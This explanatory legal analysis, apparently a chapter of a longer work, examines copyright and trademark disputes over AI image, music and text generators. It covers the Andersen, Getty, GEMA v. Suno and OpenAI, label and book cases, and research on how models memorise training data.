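The caption makes the estimate easier. "Dragon" narrows down the likely shapes, and the painter's name narrows down the colours, light and brushwork. After enough examples, the weights connect the name with whatever the pictures captioned with it have in common. No programmer defines the style, and training doesn't separate style from subject, so a prompt with Rutkowski's name may produce dragons as well as his handling of light.

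To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, with and without the user's prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + 7.5 × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The multiplier varies, but 7.5 is a common setting. It pushes the picture towards the features that distinguish Rutkowski's work from pictures in general, so his name alone can change the whole image. Users soon discovered this, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2022 that his name had appeared about 93,000 times on a site that collected prompts, compared with no more than about 2,000 times for Picasso's.

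A model needs a fair number of examples to imitate someone. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues compared how often people's names appeared in training captions with how well three models imitated their faces or art styles. Imitation improved markedly once the training data had between 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the model and the kind of imitation. The researchers did not retrain any model with more or fewer pictures, so other differences between famous and obscure artists may explain part of the result.

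Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of pictures, lets users imitate artists who fall below that threshold. In 2022 a user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert and released the result under her name, as the writer Andy Baio reported. Mengert did not own all of those pictures, because she had drawn some for clients such as Disney. An artist whose style a model imitates may therefore have no copyright claim over the pictures used to train it.

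### Three kinds of copying

An artist who objects to this could allege copying at any of three points, and she would have to prove something different at each.

| Where the copying happens | What the company or user does | What the artist has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Downloads her pictures and uses them to adjust the weights | That the company copied a picture she owns |
| In the model | Keeps or distributes weights from which software can reproduce her pictures | That the weights hold her protected expression in some form |
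| In the output | Generates a new picture | That it is substantially similar to a particular picture of hers |

Style is almost irrelevant to whether a company copies pictures in order to train on them. LAION's larger collection, LAION-5B, contains only the pictures' web addresses, so a company has to download the pictures before training. If it downloads a Rutkowski painting, it has copied the whole painting, even if users then ask only for photographs of fruit. The company's main defence is fair use, which courts have so far applied to AI training mostly in lawsuits by authors.

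Style matters much more in the output than in training, but copyright has usually allowed pictures that imitate Rutkowski's manner without repeating any of his compositions. Artists who are angry about imitation therefore have their most straightforward copyright claim over the use of their work in training, before the software generates any images.

### What the judge allowed

Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of the first complaint in October 2023, leaving only the claim that Stability had copied pictures for training. The artists had conceded that Stable Diffusion's outputs were unlikely to closely match any particular training picture, and he doubted that claims about outputs could succeed without substantial similarity. He also dismissed the right of publicity and unfair competition claims, as Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney,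 and DeviantArt* (2023) reported. Orrick let the artists amend their complaint, but told them to explain what they meant by saying that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of their work.

Seven more artists, including Rutkowski and the fantasy illustrator Gerald Brom, joined the amended complaint. Orrick's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed the copyright claims against the companies to proceed. At that early stage, he decided only that the artists' theories should be tested against evidence.

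Judge Orrick dismissed several claims for good. One was the claim that the companies had unlawfully stripped signatures, watermarks and captions from the artists' pictures. Orrick held that this claim requires an identical copy with the information missing, and the artists had not alleged that Stable Diffusion could produce an identical copy of any of their works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss* (2024) notes that he also dismissed the contract claims against DeviantArt.

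The artists' state-law claim for unjust enrichment failed. They had alleged that the companies profited from their works, but federal copyright law overrides state claims that merely duplicate it. So the artists argued instead that the companies had profited from the ability to mimic their styles and from their "artistic personas". Orrick answered that they had not alleged this in their complaint, and gave them one last chance to plead a claim outside copyright.

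### Whether the model is a copy

The artists' most ambitious theory is that Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy, or an unlawful adaptation, of the pictures it was trained on. If so, every company that distributes the model also distributes the artists' work, whatever users do with the model. In support, the artists quoted a statement by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of those images.

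Orrick was willing to consider this theory. He compared a work stored as mathematics to a film stored on videotape, which is still a copy despite the change of medium. Another judge in the same court had rejected a similar theory about Meta's text model, reasoning that nobody could regard the model itself as an adaptation of the plaintiffs' books. Orrick thought image generators might work differently enough to justify another result.

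Mostaque's description cannot be literally true of every picture. Two gigabytes spread over the five billion images in LAION-5B is 0.4 bytes each, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. The file might still hold a few pictures in detail while keeping only general patterns from the rest.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested for this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most heavily duplicated images in the training data of an early Stable Diffusion model, or 175 million pictures in all. They chose these images because the model was likely to have memorised them. An automatic comparison found 94 training images that the model had reproduced almost exactly, and a check by eye raised the total to 109, about 0.03% of the images they tried. More than half of the 109 were photographs of a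 recognisable person, and many of the others showed products, logos or posters. The model mostly memorised pictures that appeared in the data at least a hundred times.

Partial copying may be more common. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla et al., 2023) compared pictures generated from 9,000 training captions with 12 million training images. About 1.9% of the generated pictures were similar enough to a training image to count as copies of at least part of it, such as a particular sofa in a particular position. The search covered well under one per cent of the training data, so it may have missed other matches. But prompting with training captions probably produces more copying than ordinary prompts would.

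Both studies examined models from 2022, and developers have since learned to remove duplicates, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The studies support the artists' claim that memorisation happens, but they give much less support to a class action for millions of artists, because a painting that appeared online once or twice is unlikely to be recoverable. A court that accepted the artists' theory might find that Stable Diffusion contained a copy of a widely reproduced film poster but not of most of the plaintiffs' paintings.

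An English judge considered a related question after a full trial in London, where Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability. By the end of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and abandoned its claims about training and outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. That left secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies made by someone else. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stability had brought the model into the country and that making it there would have infringed Getty's copyright.

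On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. She accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some time contained a copy. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

The Getty ruling is weaker evidence against Andersen's theory than it appears. Getty did not try to prove that the model's weights contained its photographs. It argued that the copying needed to make the model was legally enough. The case therefore did not address memorised pictures of the kind Carlini and colleagues found, and a claimant who could extract her own picture from a model might have a stronger case. In the same month, a Munich court took a different view of memorised song lyrics.

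Smith also found a small amount of trade mark infringement, because early versions of the model had produced pictures with recognisable Getty or iStock watermarks. The watermarks illustrate the difference between learned features and stored pictures. The model had seen the same mark on so many photographs that it could add it to a scene no photographer had ever captured. It learns a painter's habits in much the same way, but the law treats a watermark differently because a company can own one.

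In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The hearing was due in the week of 10 November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* cautioned beforehand that the outcome would leave other questions open. If Getty wins, a company could be liable in Britain for a model trained abroad, lawfully or not, even if nobody can recover a photograph from it. Getty is also suing Stability in California, where it filed a new complaint in August 2025 and can argue directly about training.

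### A list of 4,700 names

Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of more than 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat platform where people use the service, and promoted it as a guide to the styles Midjourney could produce. Five artists on the list, Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Brom and the cartoonist Julia Kaye, sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute that Tom Waits had used to sue over an imitation of his voice.

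They first claim false endorsement, arguing that people who saw the list, or the site where Midjourney displayed pictures users had made with artists' names, would think the artists had approved of the product. Midjourney replied that the list implied no such thing, and that its chief executive had said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Orrick declined to consider that remark so early in the case and left the question of confusion for later.

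This claim concerns the use of names, so it can succeed without anyone owning a style. The voice actors who sued Lovo lost a similar claim because their cloned voices were the product and did not indicate who had made or approved it. The artists can answer that Midjourney used their names to promote its product. It is still unclear how many customers would take a list of thousands of names, some presumably of long-dead artists, as endorsements.

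The second claim comes much closer to ownership of a style. The artists say that each of them has a trade dress, or a look by which buyers recognise the source of a product, and that Midjourney profits when users imitate it. They described these looks roughly as follows:

| Artist | Claimed look |
|---|---|
| Sarah Andersen | Simple, cartoonish drawings, often in pure black and white; a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt |
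| Karla Ortiz | Classical realism mixed with impressionism, often on fantastical or macabre themes |
| Gerald Brom | Dark, gritty fantasy in traditional media, with gothic and counterculture elements |
| Grzegorz Rutkowski | Lavish fantasy scenes painted in a classical manner |
| Julia Kaye | Three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen, each showing a moment from her life |

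Orrick thought some of these elements, taken alone, were vague and possibly too broad, but he let the claim proceed because the artists had combined them with example pictures, the list of names and an explanation of how the software works. The artists describe CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, as a kind of "trade dress database" from which Midjourney can retrieve each artist's look. Midjourney also argued that artistic style is functional, which would rule out trade dress protection, but Orrick found that it had ignored the Ninth Circuit's test for functionality.

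The 2023 paper *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* gives some support to the idea that an artist's name produces an identifiable look. Casper, Guo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 professional digital artists, then used CLIP to guess which artist each picture was meant to imitate. CLIP was right 81% of the time on average, compared with less than 2% for random guessing. The researchers also matched the imitations to samples of the artists' real work.

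The study measured what CLIP could recognise, but trade dress depends on what buyers believe. CLIP was also a questionable choice for the test, because early versions of Stable Diffusion used part of it to interpret prompts. A picture generated using CLIP's representation of Rutkowski's name might be easy for CLIP to attribute to him, even if people familiar with his paintings would not be convinced. CLIP may also have recognised artists' favourite subjects as much as their style.

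Even a perfect imitation would not prove confusion. A user who types "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" knows that he did not paint the result. Someone who later finds the picture online might think he did, but the person who posted it without explanation would have done at least as much to mislead them as Midjourney. The descriptions of the artists' styles also fit other artists' work. Rutkowski's would cover a large share of fantasy book covers, including many by artists who have never heard of him, and a jury that found for him on that basis would repeat the mistake of the court that protected a painter's depictions of women in cafés. Kaye's is more specific, but another cartoonist could draw three-panel diaries with a thin pen without pretending to be her.

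The style claims may also be hard to pursue in a class action. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists estimated that the class had millions of members and said they all shared certain questions, including whether Midjourney had misappropriated their trade dress by imitating their styles. Training may raise a common question, since the same companies copied everyone's pictures in the same way. But each artist's trade dress is different, and a court would have to consider what buyers know about each artist. The companies oppose a class, arguing that individual questions would predominate.

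As evidence, Stability handed over about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 files, with no index, and Runway supplied another 60 terabytes. The artists said they had trouble finding a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify. By January 2026, eight artists, not including McKernan, remained in the case, and they were seeking to revise their complaint again with evidence of additional copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt.

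Orrick had planned to hear arguments in February 2027 on whether to certify a class and whether to decide any claims without a trial. On 28 September 2026 he moved the hearing to 29 September 2027, PayAuthors reports, and wrote that he did not expect to grant more delays. He has set no trial date.

### Studios and their characters

In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over some of the same software, but they did not need to claim rights in a style. In their complaint, they set pictures from Midjourney beside images of Darth Vader, Elsa, Shrek, the Minions and other characters. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, alleging that Midjourney produced images of Batman and Superman even for users who had asked only for a classic comic-book superhero battle.

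Copyright can protect a character separately from any one film or drawing. In a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit said that to qualify, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. A new picture of Darth Vader can therefore infringe even if no film has shown him in that pose and place. The studios can also rely on features that recur across many works, while courts have mostly refused to let painters do the same.

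A studio has a large practical advantage over an illustrator because its characters have more specific features than an illustrator's style does. Disney can point to a black helmet, a cape and a breathing mask in the output, but Rutkowski can usually point only to warm light and loose brushwork. Midjourney may have learned both in the same way, from many captioned pictures with common features. Midjourney has pleaded fair use, so the studios may lose even if Midjourney's pictures are substantially similar to their characters.

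Andersen's position is in between. Her claimed trade dress includes the woman in the striped shirt from her comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, who may well be distinctive enough for copyright to protect her as a character. If Midjourney drew that woman in a new situation, Andersen could make much the same argument as Disney. She could not make that argument if Midjourney drew a different person in simple black lines, though her readers might find that picture just as familiar.

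### Covers for ten novels

In a New York lawsuit, an artist suspected that a publisher had used AI on his work but could not identify enough protected expression in the result. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, had made covers for ten novels by Sandra Brown, a writer of romances and thrillers. Her publisher, Hachette Book Group, later reissued the books with new covers. *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (Weld, June 2025) reported that Santora had accused Hachette of using AI to derive the new designs from his artwork.

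A federal judge dismissed Santora's claims in July 2026 because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Hachette denied using AI and said its own designers had made the covers. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) notes that the original complaint mentioned AI only once, as an example of a technique Hachette might have used.

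Proof that Hachette had used a generator would probably not have saved the claim over the finished covers. It might have shown that someone fed Santora's pictures into the software, which could support a separate claim about those copies. But Hachette had commissioned his covers, so he hardly needed proof of AI use to establish access. He still had to show that the new covers copied his expression, which is difficult in a genre with strong conventions. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* lists dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold lettering among the usual features of romance covers. A designer working by hand or a generator trained on thousands of such books could use all of them.

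## GEMA and the record labels against Suno: music generators

Suno, an American company, runs a service that turns written instructions into finished songs with vocals. On 31 July 2026 a court in Munich held that Suno had infringed the copyright in six pop songs, in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA could play the judges recordings that followed particular tunes, whereas the artists suing Stability AI had conceded that its outputs were unlikely to match particular pictures. Universal and Sony are suing Suno in Massachusetts over a different copyright, and their case depends much less on what the outputs sound like.

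### Six songs and 338 requests

GEMA sued Suno over the music of the German Schlager hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", four songs made famous by Boney M. and Alphaville, and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". It made no claim over the lyrics or the recordings. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), Suno had trained its model on millions of complete recordings. Suno did not dispute that these songs were among them, or that it had copied them from YouTube.

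GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. They did not specify melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated each request word for word, then submitted one output per song as evidence.

| Song | Style requested | Identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
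| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 |

The judges listened to all the originals and outputs at the hearing and compared the notation. They applied the European test from the dispute over dining tables and shelves, asking whether creative elements of each song were recognisable in the output. The output for "Atemlos" had the same tempo and key as the original and a nearly identical chorus melody. Like the original, it ended the chorus phrases in G sharp minor, where a Schlager listener would expect a major chord. Some notes in the verse differed, but the judges thought an average listener would still recognise the song. They counted themselves as average listeners and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert.

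Some of what the court called creative comes close to style. It praised "Daddy Cool" for the question-and-answer structure of its verse and chorus, and "Mambo No. 5" for the insistent, list-like repetition in its chorus. An American judge might well exclude both from protection as common techniques. But the outputs also followed the vocal melodies with small changes, so the finding of infringement did not depend on those techniques alone.

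### From similar outputs to a copy in the model

GEMA also argued that the model contained copies of the songs. Nobody can find a song such as "Rasputin" by inspecting the model's weights, so the judges had to infer memorisation from its outputs. They knew that Suno had trained on the songs and that the outputs resembled them at length, and considered what besides memorisation could explain the resemblance.

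Suno attributed the similarities to the lyrics, arguing that the number of syllables and their stresses dictate rhythm and melodic contour. The judges answered that a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. Words influence where the accents fall, but they do not determine the pitches, chords or tempo. The judges also ruled out chance because the matching passages were so long and complex. They cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study in which Suno's model produced music close to the original when given nonsense words that sounded like a song's lyrics. That result is hard to explain unless the model had linked those sounds to that tune in training.

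Suno objected that its model's weights are too small to hold even 1% of the training data. But GEMA only had to prove that the model contained six songs, all of them hits. Models tend to memorise material that is repeated in their training data, and Suno acknowledged that its data could include several versions of a song.

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation from which people can perceive the work, if necessary with the help of a device. An MP3 file counts, although it discards part of the sound. The judges reasoned that a model also counts if a user with an ordinary computer can get the song out of it, even though no "parameter player" can read the song directly from the weights. Copies of the model had been stored on servers in Germany, so the infringement took place there. The English ruling against Getty does not directly contradict the German one, because Getty, unlike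 GEMA, had not tried to prove memorisation.

### Choosing the closest output

GEMA told the court that its other outputs also infringed and that it had picked the clearest example for each song. Suno disputed this, and GEMA never filed the others. The evidence therefore does not show how many of the 176 requests for "Atemlos" produced a close match.

The number of requests has limited bearing on whether the model had memorised a song. Repeating a request doesn't change the model's weights or probabilities, and the results vary only because the software picks at random among likely continuations. If the model had learned only what Schlager generally sounds like, more requests would mostly produce other Schlager tunes. Suno returns two recordings per request, so GEMA had about 352 to choose from, but even eight notes allow millions of different tunes, and the "Atemlos" output followed the original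 through a verse, a pre-chorus, a chorus and a post-chorus. Real pop melodies are much more alike than random ones, so picking the closest match from many recordings is a more serious concern for a short, simple passage. The shortest passage in the case was the "Mambo No. 5" chorus, for which GEMA needed only four requests.

A selected example is much weaker evidence of how often the model reproduces a song. Suppose each request independently has a chance *p* of giving a close match. The chance of at least one match in *n* requests is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 83% for 176 requests and 4% for four. The "Atemlos" output is therefore compatible with the model reproducing that song very rarely, while the "Mambo No. 5" output suggests that the model reproduces that one fairly often. Even this is uncertain, since GEMA may have already had several matches for "Atemlos" and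 kept trying for a better one.

GEMA may also have chosen the six songs because Suno produced similar outputs for them. It sent Suno 3,779 requests, and the judges considered only the 338 that concerned the six works. If GEMA tried many other songs and got nothing similar, the finding about these six would still stand, but it would be weak evidence about the average song in the training data.

A control test with songs released after Suno finished training would have made GEMA's evidence stronger. The tester would enter these songs' lyrics the same number of times, choose the closest outputs by the same rule and ask listeners to rate how closely each output, including GEMA's, matched its song, without telling them which songs were new. If the new songs produced far weaker matches, neither genre conventions nor selection could explain GEMA's results. A neutral expert could have run this test,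 but the judges declined to appoint one on memorisation as well.

The missing outputs counted against GEMA on one claim, that Suno had made the songs available to the public on demand. That right applies only if people can get a work when they choose, and the judges did not think this was true of a song that might take 176 requests to generate. They found instead that Suno had infringed a broader right to communicate works to the public.

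### Lyrics from ChatGPT

The same chamber had first used this method on 11 November 2025, in GEMA's case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), very simple prompts had led ChatGPT to print complete lyrics, such as those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) contain both steps of the later reasoning: a court may infer memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt, and a memorised work is a copy because it can be made perceptible again. PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges ruled out chance in this case too, because of the texts' length and complexity.

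The evidence against OpenAI was easier to assess. Anyone can recognise a long run of identical words without a musicologist's help, and no convention of German pop would lead a program to write Grönemeyer's verses. A request for a song's lyrics also contains almost none of them, whereas GEMA gave Suno the complete lyrics and compared the music. The judges therefore had to decide how much the words had contributed and how similar two melodies have to be to count as copying. If a higher court in the OpenAI case rejects the inference from a model's output to what the model contains, the Suno ruling will be hard to defend. That appeal was pending in Munich in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

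### Responsibility for the output

Suno argued that GEMA alone was responsible for the outputs because GEMA's staff had typed in famous lyrics in breach of the terms of use. The judges held Suno responsible. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that, because GEMA's prompts did not specify the music, the judges attributed the outputs to the training data and the model's architecture, both of which Suno controlled. They had taken the same view of ChatGPT. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that simple prompts did not make the user liable instead of OpenAI.

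Suno also claimed the protection that EU law gives to hosting services, such as sites where people post their own videos. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the court rejected this claim because it regarded the outputs as Suno's own content.

This reasoning is persuasive for GEMA's requests, but it depends on how little GEMA specified. Suno also lets people upload sample recordings. Someone who uploads "Daddy Cool" and asks for a cover version has supplied the melody, and a court could reasonably assign them more of the responsibility. The judges also did not have to decide whether a customer who unknowingly publishes a tune the model memorised would be liable alongside Suno.

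### A blameless user

That customer cannot compare her new song with millions of recordings. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition of when such a person should be safe. The definition is based on a practice in the software industry, where a company that wants a compatible product gives its engineers a description of a rival's program but keeps them away from the code, so that any similarity in the result is a coincidence.

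In Cohen's imaginary clean room, a person uses a model trained by the same method as the real one, but on data that leaves out one copyrighted work and everything derived from it. She uses it the same way she uses the real model. She is blameless if, whichever work is left out, she has at most a tiny chance, β, of producing something substantially similar to that work or to any other protected work missing from the data. A training method is "clean" if every blameless user of the real model has at most a small chance, κ, of producing something substantially similar to any protected work.

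For example, a baker writes her own words about bread and asks for a cheerful disco jingle. A model that had never encountered "Daddy Cool" or any cover of it might give her the tune once in a billion attempts, and the same is true of every other song. If the real model gives her the tune once in fifty attempts, the training method fails any standard stricter than 2%, and the fault lies with the training, not with her. Her neighbour hums "Daddy Cool" into the microphone and asks for an arrangement. He would get the tune even from a model that had never encountered it, so the definition offers no guarantee in his case.

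GEMA's testers fall between the baker and her neighbour. They typed in protected lyrics, which any model would have reproduced, so strictly speaking they are not blameless under Cohen's definition. But GEMA sued only over the music. A model trained without "Rasputin" would hardly ever have set those lyrics to that tune, so for the melody, Cohen's comparison supports the court's decision to blame Suno.

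Cohen proves that some training methods meet the definition. They use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single item can change the model much. The training data must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. The risk is then at most roughly e^ε × β × N, where ε measures how much influence one item can have and N is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and a user whose β is one in a billion, the bound is about 3%. With a β of one in a million, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could achieve a β between those two values, and describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

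It would be especially hard to apply to pop music, because a hit exists in live versions, remixes and covers, and a company would have to find them all and keep only one. Training data like Suno's, with several versions of some songs, does not qualify. Cohen does not claim that blameless users are safe under current law. Liability under American copyright law generally does not require fault, so the baker could be liable for a tune she had never heard.

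### American fair use in a German court

Suno had trained its model in the United States, and GEMA wanted the Munich court to rule on that too. A German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court, and the judges applied it to acts abroad. They then worked out the American law themselves. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) describes how they found all four fair use factors against Suno:

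1. Suno had not transformed the songs, since its outputs closely resembled them. It had also got around YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides the address of each media file behind a frequently changing code, and the judges treated this as a sign of bad faith.
2. The songs were creative works, and the outputs drew on their creative elements.
3. Suno's copies had not stayed behind the scenes, because the public could hear the works in the outputs.
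4. The outputs could replace the originals. The judges pointed to YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, and held that Suno had failed to prove the absence of harm.

Two American judges had accepted fair use for training on books in 2025. The Munich judges distinguished those cases because neither American judge had been shown infringing outputs. They added that "not all models memorize their training data". Their reasoning could therefore permit a generator that learns how disco works but never reproduces a disco song.

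The weakest part is the estimate of market harm. PPC Land reports that the judges noted Suno's 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 and thought the effect on the market significant even if only every fourth or every 176th prompt produced a similar song. Those fractions come from prompts containing the full lyrics of a hit. Someone who just asks for a birthday song does not run the same risk of getting a similar song, so the fractions do not apply to all of Suno's visitors. The tutorials are better evidence that some people used Suno to make covers, but they do not show how many did.

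The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in models in Germany, offering such models there and distributing the infringing versions. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its use of four of the songs and its revenue from them, and pay damages for those songs in an amount still to be determined. GEMA may publish the ruling in a national newspaper at Suno's expense once it is final. The judgment was open to appeal.

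### Universal and Sony in Massachusetts

The American record companies cannot simply repeat GEMA's case. GEMA represents composers, and a new recording of a composer's tune infringes the composition whoever performs it. The labels are suing over sound recordings, which under section 114(b) do not include imitations made with new sounds. The difference matters a great deal for what Suno can lawfully produce in the United States:

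| Suno's output | Copyright in the composition | Copyright in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| A new disco song in the manner of Boney M. | No infringement | No infringement |
| The tune of "Daddy Cool" with new voices and instruments | Infringement, unless fair use applies | No infringement if the sounds are new |
| A near-exact reproduction of the Boney M. record | Infringement, unless fair use applies | Unsettled, because a model trained on the record may not make its sounds independently |

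Suno relies on this rule to argue that recordings that only sound alike are lawful. The labels' main claim therefore concerns the copies Suno made for training. They filed their first suit in June 2024 over 560 recordings. They filed a second over another 60,202 on 18 September 2026, after the judge said those works belonged in a parallel case (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). Suno has admitted using a download tool called YT-DLP to take training audio from YouTube (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). It pleads fair use and accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights.

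Suno argues that learning is not infringement. It told the Munich court that it had copied songs only to extract information about musical style, structure and relationships. A teenager can listen to a hundred disco records and then write a disco song without a license from Boney M., and Suno says its model does much the same. The comparison works for style, which neither has to license, but it works less well for copying, because the teenager can learn from the radio without making a copy, while Suno had to download and store complete recordings.

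Suno has a better argument from software cases, in which American courts have allowed companies to copy a whole program privately to study its unprotected parts and build something compatible. If musical style is also unprotected, the same reasoning might excuse copying records to learn it. The labels can answer that Suno uses what it learned to flood the market for their records. Under the theory of market dilution, a flood of competing works can harm a copyright owner even if none of them infringes.

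The labels also accuse Suno of stream ripping, or saving audio that YouTube provides only for playing. Section 1201(a) of US copyright law forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a work. Suno argued in Munich that YouTube's rolling cipher controls only copying, since anyone can already hear the songs on the site. The German judges rejected that argument, but their view does not bind the American court. Because the claim concerns how Suno obtained the recordings, the labels can win it without showing that any output resembles one of theirs.

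Suno has since released newer models, called v6. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train these on unlicensed music too. Musicians have raised a separate complaint about identity. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a proposed class action in which the songwriter Jason Isbell and others accuse Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify them. Their complaint is closer to Bette Midler's than to the labels'.

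In New York, Sony is suing Udio, a music generator that competes with Suno. Sony filed a second suit in July 2026 over thousands of recordings, after a judge refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. By then, Sony was the only major label without a licensing deal with Udio (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*).

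Reports from 2026 give different dates for the next stage of the Massachusetts case because the schedule has changed. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV issued an order on 30 October that makes the first expert reports due on 28 January 2027 and motions to decide the case without a trial due on 22 June 2027. The same day, Suno asked him to pause the second suit until he has ruled on fair use in the first, an option he had raised in August. He is therefore unlikely to decide before the second half of 2027 whether competition from songs that copy no particular recording counts against Suno.

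## The book cases: whether competition in style counts as harm

An AI company may lose its fair use defence because its model produces imitations, even lawful ones. A new disco song in the style of Boney M. infringes nothing, but Suno copied whole records so that its model could produce such songs. Under the fourth fair use factor, courts consider how that copying affects the market for the records, and judges disagree about whether to count sales lost to songs that copy no protected expression. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in cases about books. They gave opposite answers on whether such lost sales count, but both found that the training before them was fair use.

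### Seven million pirated books

Both cases concerned large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write text of their own. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), a novelist and two non-fiction authors sued Anthropic, which had built a library for training Claude. According to Judge William Alsup, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It valued well-written books most because its customers wanted Claude to write well.

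Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the copies Anthropic had bought. He held that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on that claim. Anthropic settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works. Anthropic therefore paid for how it got the books, not for training Claude on them, and no appeal court reviewed what Alsup had said about competition.

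In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights. It then downloaded books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer books free whether or not they are under copyright. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, though he wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

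Neither case depended on copied passages in the output. The authors in Alsup's case did not claim that Claude had given users anything that infringed their books, and Anthropic had added software to filter Claude's answers. In the Meta case, neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them. The authors' remaining fear was of new books that resembled theirs only in subject, genre or manner.

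### Teaching schoolchildren to write

Alsup was willing to assume that training would lead to a huge number of competing books, but he thought this made no legal difference. He likened the authors' complaint to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, the Copyright Act exists to advance original writing and does not shield authors from competition.

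Alsup cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), one of the software cases that let a company copy a program to build something compatible. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, but the Ninth Circuit found fair use. Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues, in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, consider Alsup's position consistent with that decision, which treated a growing supply of games as the kind of result copyright was meant to encourage.

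Alsup applied the same reasoning to style. He said that people have always learned from the "stylistic solutions to recurring writing problems" in the books they read, and that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe. He cited Learned Hand's opinion on *Abie's Irish Rose* to show that copyright leaves such things free. He also observed that Claude had not reproduced any one author's identifiable style, and he did not decide whether copyright could protect one. His ruling therefore leaves open the case of a model built to imitate a single novelist.

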